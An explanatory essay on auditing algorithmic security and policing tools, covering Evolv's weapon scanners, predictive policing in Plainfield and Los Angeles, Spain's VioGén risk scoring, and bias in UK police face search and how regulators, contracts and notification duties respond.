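### Evolv's two test reports

Evolv, whose scanner missed the knife later used in a school stabbing, had commissioned a test of its Express scanner from NCS4, a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4 produced a public report and a private one. In 2022 the BBC reported that the scanner's average score in the public report was 2.84 out of 3, while in the private one it missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, had obtained the private report through a records request.

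If 10 of the 24 walk-throughs were misses, the sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 24% to 61%. But even a 24% miss rate is incompatible with a claim to detect all weapons.

IPVM accused Evolv of editing the public report before its release. Evolv's defence was that publishing a scanner's weaknesses could help an attacker. That is a good reason to keep some details private, as governments do with explosive detectors, but it doesn't justify giving a school a high average score without telling it that one kind of weapon often got through. The tester could have given serious buyers the full results in confidence, or published a summary that said plainly that detection was much worse for some weapons than others.

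In 2024 the BBC reported that Evolv had wrongly claimed that a UK government security agency had tested its scanner. Evolv then said that a private laboratory, Metrix NDT, had "validated" the scanner against the agency's specifications. Metrix said that it had tested the scanner but that "validated" was not correct. Outsiders had tested the scanner in both countries, but only someone with the original reports could tell what the tests had shown.

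### Counting alarms in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried Evolv scanners for 30 days at 20 subway stations and later published the totals. The police scanned 2,749 people. The scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

| | Number | Share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | 12 | 9.2% |
| Guns | 0 | 0% |
| False alarms | 118 | 90.8% |
| All alarms | 130 | 100% |

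About one alarm in 11 was therefore for a real weapon, if all the knives count as weapons. The Associated Press reported that the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that passengers may carry. If all the knives were legal, none of the alarms was for an item the police were looking for.

The scanners falsely flagged 4.3% of the people without a detected weapon. Guns are rare among passengers, and if one person in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanners caught every one, they would still raise about 430 false alarms for each gun. The trial provides no estimate of how many weapons the scanners missed, because the police did not search everyone who passed without an alarm. Sending test staff through with dummy weapons could have provided one at little extra cost.

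The share of alarms caused by real weapons also depends on whether law enforcement officers' guns are counted. At a Bronx hospital that had tried the scanners earlier, about 85% of alarms were false, according to the New York news site Hell Gate. Officers carrying their own guns set off most of the rest, and other people with weapons set off fewer than 1% of all alarms. The vendor could correctly count the officers' guns as detections, but detecting them was no use to the hospital.

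### What the FTC had to prove

The FTC had to decide whether Evolv had evidence for its advertising, so, unlike a testing laboratory, it didn't need to establish the scanner's true error rate. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, says the first count of the complaint accused the company of "false and unsubstantiated" claims about the scanner's effectiveness. A company can lose because its claims are unsubstantiated, even if nobody knows exactly how well its product works.

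The FTC also disputed Evolv's claims that its scanners would ignore harmless items such as laptops and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. The agency's five commissioners voted unanimously to sue. The FTC and Evolv had already agreed on a settlement, and the FTC asked a federal court to approve it in its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its testing and the results, among other things.

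The case settled, so no court tested the allegations, and the settlement did not give buyers an independent detection rate. But requiring sellers to prove their claims suits a market where buyers can't easily check the product. A regulator could likewise ask a gunshot detection company for the evidence behind "97% accurate".

### Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that marked small squares on a map as likely places for particular crimes. In October 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, compared 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. The predictions covered February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults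 and 0.1% for burglaries.

The reporters got access partly by luck, because they had found millions of the company's predictions on an unsecured server during an earlier investigation. They also needed to know which squares the police had patrolled, since a patrol might prevent the predicted crime and make an accurate prediction look wrong. Only two of the 38 police departments in the earlier investigation had provided such data. In Plainfield, the reporters could examine predictions for places that officers had not patrolled. A police captain also told them that the department had hardly used the software, which made it less likely that patrols had affected the results.

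A success rate below 1% needs to be compared with chance, because rare events are hard to predict in a small square. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 squares of 500 feet by 500 feet. If the city had one robbery or serious assault a day and each prediction lasted all day, a square picked at random would be right about 0.15% of the time. The 0.6% success rate for those crimes would then be four times better than guessing. If the city also had one burglary a day, the 0.1% rate for burglary would be slightly worse than guessing. The real comparison depends on Plainfield's crime figures and the length of each prediction, but the software could do much better against chance for one crime than for another.

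In a 2015 paper on trials in Los Angeles and Kent, George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, reported that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. They measured the share of crimes that fell inside the marked squares, while The Markup measured the share of predictions that came true. Software can beat an analyst on the first measure and still send officers to hundreds of places where no crime occurs for each crime they might prevent.

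### When the police records hide the bias

The Markup could check only whether predictions matched *reported* crime. Reported crime is a fairly good measure of car theft, because owners need a police report to claim on their insurance, but a bad measure of drug offences, because police mostly find those in the places where they look for them.

Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month. Police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. Software trained on these records predicts that two-thirds of the crime will occur in the first district. An auditor then checks the predictions against next month's records, which again show 40 and 20, and finds no bias. If the police respond by moving more patrols to the first district, its share of recorded offences will rise, which will seem to confirm the predictions.

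In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They found that it would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as White residents, although health survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol has said that it avoids drug crime because of this bias and relies on crimes that victims report. That removes much of the bias that comes from where police patrol, but people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police than in others. Auditors can partly address this by comparing predictions with data from outside the police, such as victim surveys, hospital admissions or insurance claims.

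### Los Angeles reads its own files

The Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Department had inside access to the department when he reviewed its data-driven programmes in March 2019. They included PredPol and a list of "chronic offenders" ranked by points for things such as gang membership and previous arrests. Each recorded street contact with an officer added a point. Someone in a heavily patrolled area could therefore move up the list because police kept stopping them, and a higher place on the list could lead to more stops.

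The Inspector General found that 44% of the people on the list had one arrest or none for violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. Police stations had also used different methods to choose people. He did not need to test whether predictions came true to make these findings, because he could compare the list with its stated purpose of finding the most violent offenders.

He could say much less about whether the programmes reduced crime. Even with full access to the department's files, he found it difficult to draw firm conclusions about PredPol because the data were inconsistent, including the records of how long officers spent in the marked areas.

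### Auditing VioGén from outside

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire with the woman, and the software assigns a risk level, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", that determines what protection she gets. Officers can raise the level, but they kept the one the software assigned in about 95% of cases, according to Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms.

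Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside, but the interior ministry did not give it access. In 2022 Eticas published an outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of abuse, using official statistics and interviews with 31 women and several lawyers. Many of the women had struggled with the questionnaire, which they often answered soon after an attack. Eticas calculated that only about one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it.

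Thirty-one interviews can reveal a fault in how police ask the questions that a test of the formula would miss. But they can't be used to measure how often the formula is wrong, especially because women who contact a support group may have had worse experiences than others.

A Spanish judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed and found that the system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk, the New York Times reported in 2024. Most women receive those ratings, so the 55 deaths don't by themselves show that the ratings fail to distinguish risk. If one in seven women is rated medium or above, the 43 killings in that group imply a risk nearly five times as high as in the lower group. The software would then be sorting women by risk to some extent, but would still have left most of those who died with little protection.

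Even that calculation is uncertain, because the rating affects the outcome. Protection may have saved some women with high ratings, and some women with low ratings may have died for lack of it. Both would make the software look less accurate than it is. An auditor could use the ministry's case files to estimate the effect of protection by comparing women who scored just above and just below the cutoff for stronger protection, since their risks should be similar. If the women above the cutoff later suffered much less violence, the protection was probably working, and the ministry would have a reason to lower the cutoff.

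## What happens after an audit finds a fault

An auditor can usually only report a fault to the people who run a system, and they may have reasons not to change it. If an audit showed that VioGén's cutoff left too many women unprotected, it would be up to Spain's interior ministry to lower it. In 2024, British police chiefs learned that the face search in the Police National Database was biased. They used a remedy for about a month and then dropped it.

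### Fifteen months with a known bias

Some evidence of the bias existed before 2024. The Home Office had upgraded the database's search software in 2021 to a Cognitec version from 2020. Wilding and Boffey report that the department's tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The table draws on their account, the ICO's statements and a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

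| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find differences by sex and race |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office and police bodies commission the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and then order a higher match threshold |
| About a month later | The chiefs reverse the order |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers first learn of the bias |
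| April 2025 | The Home Office has the final report |
| August 2025 | The ICO, still unaware of the bias, publishes an audit of two Welsh forces |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to internal police documents, it significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit". At the rate police were using the database, they made roughly 300,000 searches between the reversal and publication.

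The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold they had gone back to. But the Home Office has said the software found the right person in over 99% of NPL's searches at the setting police use. In those tests, it reached 99% only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches were far more common for Black and Asian people than for White people. The department describes this as a problem "in a limited set of circumstances", but police normally use the software in those circumstances.

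When the audit was published, bodies that might have expected to hear about the fault sooner complained. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it was disappointing that nobody had told it and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said in a statement (APCC, 2025) that police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards.

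The Home Office's main response was to buy the Idemia algorithm, which had done very well on NPL's photographs. Cognitec also had newer versions of its algorithm, one of which might have been less biased, but someone would have had to test it. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try the Idemia algorithm in operational conditions early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. Police inspectors still reported a biased algorithm in November 2026, so forces were probably using the old one for at least part of the inspection.

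### What the police stood to lose

For every 1,000 searches, the higher threshold reduced the number that returned a possible match from 560 to 140. If one in ten of the 420 lost results included the right person, detectives lost 42 good leads, some of which could have been in rape or murder cases. If half did, they lost 210. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

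NPL's results suggest that most of the lost matches were wrong, since raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed only about 7% of the correct ones. But NPL used good photographs, and a blurred CCTV image may score poorly even against the right face, so detectives could have lost a much larger share of their correct matches. The police could check this by taking solved cases in which other evidence identified the offender, running the original images at both thresholds, and counting how often the higher threshold removed the right person.

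A threshold between the two might also have been worth trying. At 0.85, the software still found 97.4% of the people in NPL's test, and the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant. With a database about a hundred times as large as NPL's, false matches would be more common at any setting, so this threshold would also need testing on real searches.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. He may be right, but *Bridges* doesn't decide the question. In that case, South Wales Police breached its equality duty by failing to look for bias, whereas the police chiefs had found bias and weighed it against the loss of leads.

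### Can human review make up for biased software?

The police also argued that software never decides whom to investigate. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Both are supposed to treat the result as intelligence that needs other evidence to support it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

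Even very good reviewers wouldn't reduce the disparity unless they caught a larger share of the false matches in the groups that have more of them. In NPL's test at a threshold of 0.8, 10,000 searches for people who weren't in the database would produce false matches in about 550 cases if the subjects were Black and 4 if they were White. If operators rejected 95% of these in each group, about 28 and 0.2 would remain, which would put far fewer people at risk but leave the ratio the same.

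There is also reason to doubt that reviewers are this good. Their job is unusually hard because the software picks out the most similar faces among millions. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White et al., 2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. When they had to decide which candidate, if any, matched an adult's photograph, they were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, so routine practice doesn't seem to help. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better than both groups, which suggests that thorough training or careful selection does.

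In 2025, when police chiefs already knew of the bias, the police inspectorate urged forces to make fuller use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. NPL's report came out later, and the government then asked the same inspectorate to examine how police used the searches and whether the bias had affected anyone.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. Others did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.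 Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred images and pictures containing several faces.

"A small number of cases" implies that most officers whose work the inspectors examined did make other checks, so these findings don't show that human review usually fails. But the police chiefs had defended the lower threshold by saying that officers check every match, and the inspectors found those checks unreliable. The police had also reissued their training and guidance in response to NPL's findings. Some of the cases may predate this, but an investigator who still thought a match was evidence had evidently not absorbed the new guidance.

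Even occasional lapses matter because police run so many searches. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports in its article on the inspection, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), that British police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% produced at least one possible match. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the faces match in about 590 searches a day. If officers mishandled one in 1,000 of these, that would be more than 200 a year.

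Police did not always log their searches, which makes it difficult to answer the government's question about whether the bias had affected anyone. An inspector can't trace a wrongful arrest to an unrecorded search, so a lack of reported wrongful arrests is less reassuring if the records are incomplete. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, responded that the police remained committed to using the technology responsibly and were pleased that the inspectorate had recognised its "exciting possibilities".

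### What it means to accept a recommendation

Police forces have made more formal promises after data protection audits. By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces had accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO's main concerns included senior oversight of the staff who use face recognition.

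Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO found better compliance for live face recognition than for retrospective searches. One reason may be that campaigners and journalists can watch a van in the street but not a search of stored photographs, which gives forces more incentive to have their paperwork in order for live use. The ICO said it had seen some good practice but that forces still needed to make "significant improvements".

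A force that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act, and one that partly accepts it may have left out the difficult part. The ICO says it keeps in touch with forces as they carry out its recommendations, but outsiders have little information for judging their progress. Computer Weekly reports that the summary of the first audit, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, gave each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches, but not what the forces had to change. The forces welcomed the audit as independent assurance of how far they were complying with data protection law.

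That audit also shows that auditors can miss a major risk when others withhold a finding. It covered retrospective searches, and the ICO published its summary almost a year after police chiefs had learned of the bias in the national database. The auditors could check whether the forces had assessed the risks of their searches, but they didn't know about the bias, which was one of the largest risks.

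In November 2022 the inspector general for New York City's police, part of the city's Department of Investigation, reported on whether the NYPD was following the city's surveillance ordinance. The police had published policies for their surveillance technology, but many were too general to be useful, and some covered several different technologies at once. The inspector general made 15 recommendations but could not force the police to accept them, and the police rejected most. In 2025 the city council turned some of the rejected ideas into law, including a requirement for separate policies for different technologies.

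### Do vendors respond to publicity?

The best-known evidence that publishing an audit can change a product comes from Gender Shades, which found racial and sex differences in commercial face analysis before NIST measured them in face recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in 2017 and published the results in February 2018. The products had to classify each of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries as showing a man or a woman.

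Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
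| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0% |

All three named companies improved most for the group their products had served worst. In 2018 the two unnamed companies made errors about as often as the named ones had in 2017. We would expect this if publicity had pushed the named companies to fix a problem their competitors were still ignoring.

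The comparison can't prove that naming the companies made them improve, though. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows whether they had also improved since 2017 from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick the named companies at random, and Microsoft, for instance, may have been planning an update anyway. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single company's plans could change the result. A proper experiment would test more products, publish the results for a random half and test all of them again.

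Companies could also have improved their results on these photographs without improving as much on others. They knew what kind of pictures the auditors used, and only about 270 of the images showed darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Raji could have guarded against this by also testing on a second, secret set, as the Home Office did when it tested video analytics.

Amazon objected that the auditors had tested how well its software guessed a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising faces. The objection is fair and limits what the improvements mean for policing. A product can learn to tell that a Black woman is a woman and still confuse her with another Black woman. In December 2019, more than a year after the named companies improved their products, NIST found that false match rates differed by up to a hundredfold between demographic groups.

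Some large gaps between demographic groups remain. CaraComp reports that, according to research covered by the Federation of American Scientists, the top-performing system as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for East European men aged 35 to 50. Those two groups are probably close to the extremes, so the ratio isn't comparable with one between all women and all men. But it shows that a vendor can lead the accuracy table without fixing this problem. NIST's published results also include algorithms with much smaller gaps, which buyers concerned about bias can choose. If buyers look only at overall accuracy, publishing the results gives vendors little reason to narrow the gaps.

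Publicity can also drive a company out of the market. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not supply it to American police for the time being. Audits had already made the products controversial, but because of the protests it is impossible to say how much the audits influenced these decisions. Police forces could still buy from specialist companies that cared less about their public image.

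### Who has to hear about a fault

The police chiefs and the Home Office could keep NPL's findings from the ICO for over a year partly because British law has no clear duty to report a biased algorithm. Organisations must normally tell the ICO about a personal data breach within 72 hours, but a breach means a security failure, such as losing a file or letting the wrong person read it, so software that works as designed but returns the wrong faces doesn't count. A force must also consult the ICO before it starts using software that still poses a high risk, but that rule doesn't clearly cover a fault found years later.

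The EU's AI Act will be stricter once its high-risk rules apply to police in December 2027. If an organisation has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system. It must also tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Under such a rule, the British chiefs could hardly have restored the old threshold without a regulator knowing. They might have argued that human review kept the risk low, but they would have had to persuade the regulator, which is outside the police.

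A duty to tell a regulator also works when there are good reasons to delay publication. The Home Office could say that it needed time to check NPL's figures or buy a replacement, and there was no final report until April 2025. But these reasons for delaying publication don't explain why the ICO had to wait until the week before it to be told.

### The power to stop a system

A regulator with enough power can make a company stop using a system, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did with the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The company used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, that these were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Staff had followed customers, searched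 them and accused them in front of their families. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any software built from them.

The FTC regulates businesses, so it could not do the same to a police department. In Britain the ICO can order an organisation to stop handling personal data unlawfully. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning staff faces and fingerprints to record attendance. The ICO could in principle make a similar order against a police force, but it would need to show a breach of data protection law, and a high error rate alone might not be enough. The planned British watchdog for police technology would have to ask a court for an injunction.

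A regulator that can only switch a system off may hesitate to do so, because the same searches also identify murderers and missing people. For the national database, an order to keep the higher threshold until the police had tested a better setting would have been easier to defend than a ban. It would also have given forces an urgent reason to produce the missing figures on lost leads. Essex Police paused its own live face recognition and showed that a force can manage for some months without a system it has doubts about, although it was free to decide when to start again.

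### Contracts and updates

A good contract lets a buyer act without waiting for a regulator. If the error rate for any group exceeds an agreed limit, the contract can require the vendor to fix the fault by a certain date, refund part of the price or let the buyer end the contract without a penalty. But these terms help the people affected only if the buyer wants to use them. The police chiefs were asking for more matches, and no contract with Cognitec would have stopped them from lowering the threshold.

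Contracts are more useful for controlling updates. A vendor may introduce a new fault while fixing the one an auditor found. This could happen in Essex, where Corsight changed its software after the Cambridge study and neither laboratory has tested the new settings on the force's cameras. A force can insist on testing each new version before it replaces the old one, and on being able to return to the old version.

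The test is easier than the original audit because the laboratory can run both versions on the same photographs. Suppose it runs 4,000 searches for people who aren't in the database. The old version wrongly returns someone in 100 of them and the new version in 60. If 50 of those searches fooled both versions, 50 fooled only the old one and 10 fooled only the new one. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the searches on which the versions agreed:

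(50 − 10)² ÷ (50 + 10) ≈ 26.7

If the two versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. As with other tests, the laboratory would have to account for any people who appear in several photographs.

It should then repeat the comparison for each group. If Black women accounted for 20 of the old version's 100 false matches and 30 of the new version's 60, the update would have reduced false matches overall but increased them for Black women. A new version may also score faces on a different scale, so the force can't assume that a threshold of 0.8 is as strict as it was before. Some changes that don't come from the vendor also require a new test, such as a different threshold, new cameras or a much larger database.

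The laboratory should keep at least some of its photographs secret from the vendor and add new ones from time to time, particularly of the kind that caused earlier mistakes. CCTV stills from solved cases would be ideal for a police force, because they resemble the pictures it will search with.

### Telling the people affected

Someone police questioned because of a false match may not know that software was involved, and without knowing that, they can't complain to the ICO or sue for discrimination. Some of these people should not have been in the database. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which can include pictures of people who were never convicted.

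Police could not reasonably write to everybody whose face appears in a list of possible matches. They would have to send hundreds of thousands of letters a year, most of them about matches that an operator rejected in seconds, and some letters would warn a real suspect. Telling only the people police have stopped, questioned or arrested because of a match would involve far fewer cases, and police could delay the notice until the investigation ended.

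When an audit finds a fault, someone also needs to review earlier cases. Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020 after face recognition wrongly linked him to a watch theft. In a June 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit's police agreed to review every case since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. They must tell prosecutors if they find they arrested someone without independent evidence.

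A British review could start with searches where police acted on a candidate who scored below the threshold that the chiefs briefly adopted in 2024. NPL's results suggest that those matches are the most likely to be wrong. The review would need records of which searches led to which arrests, and the inspectors found that police had not always kept them.
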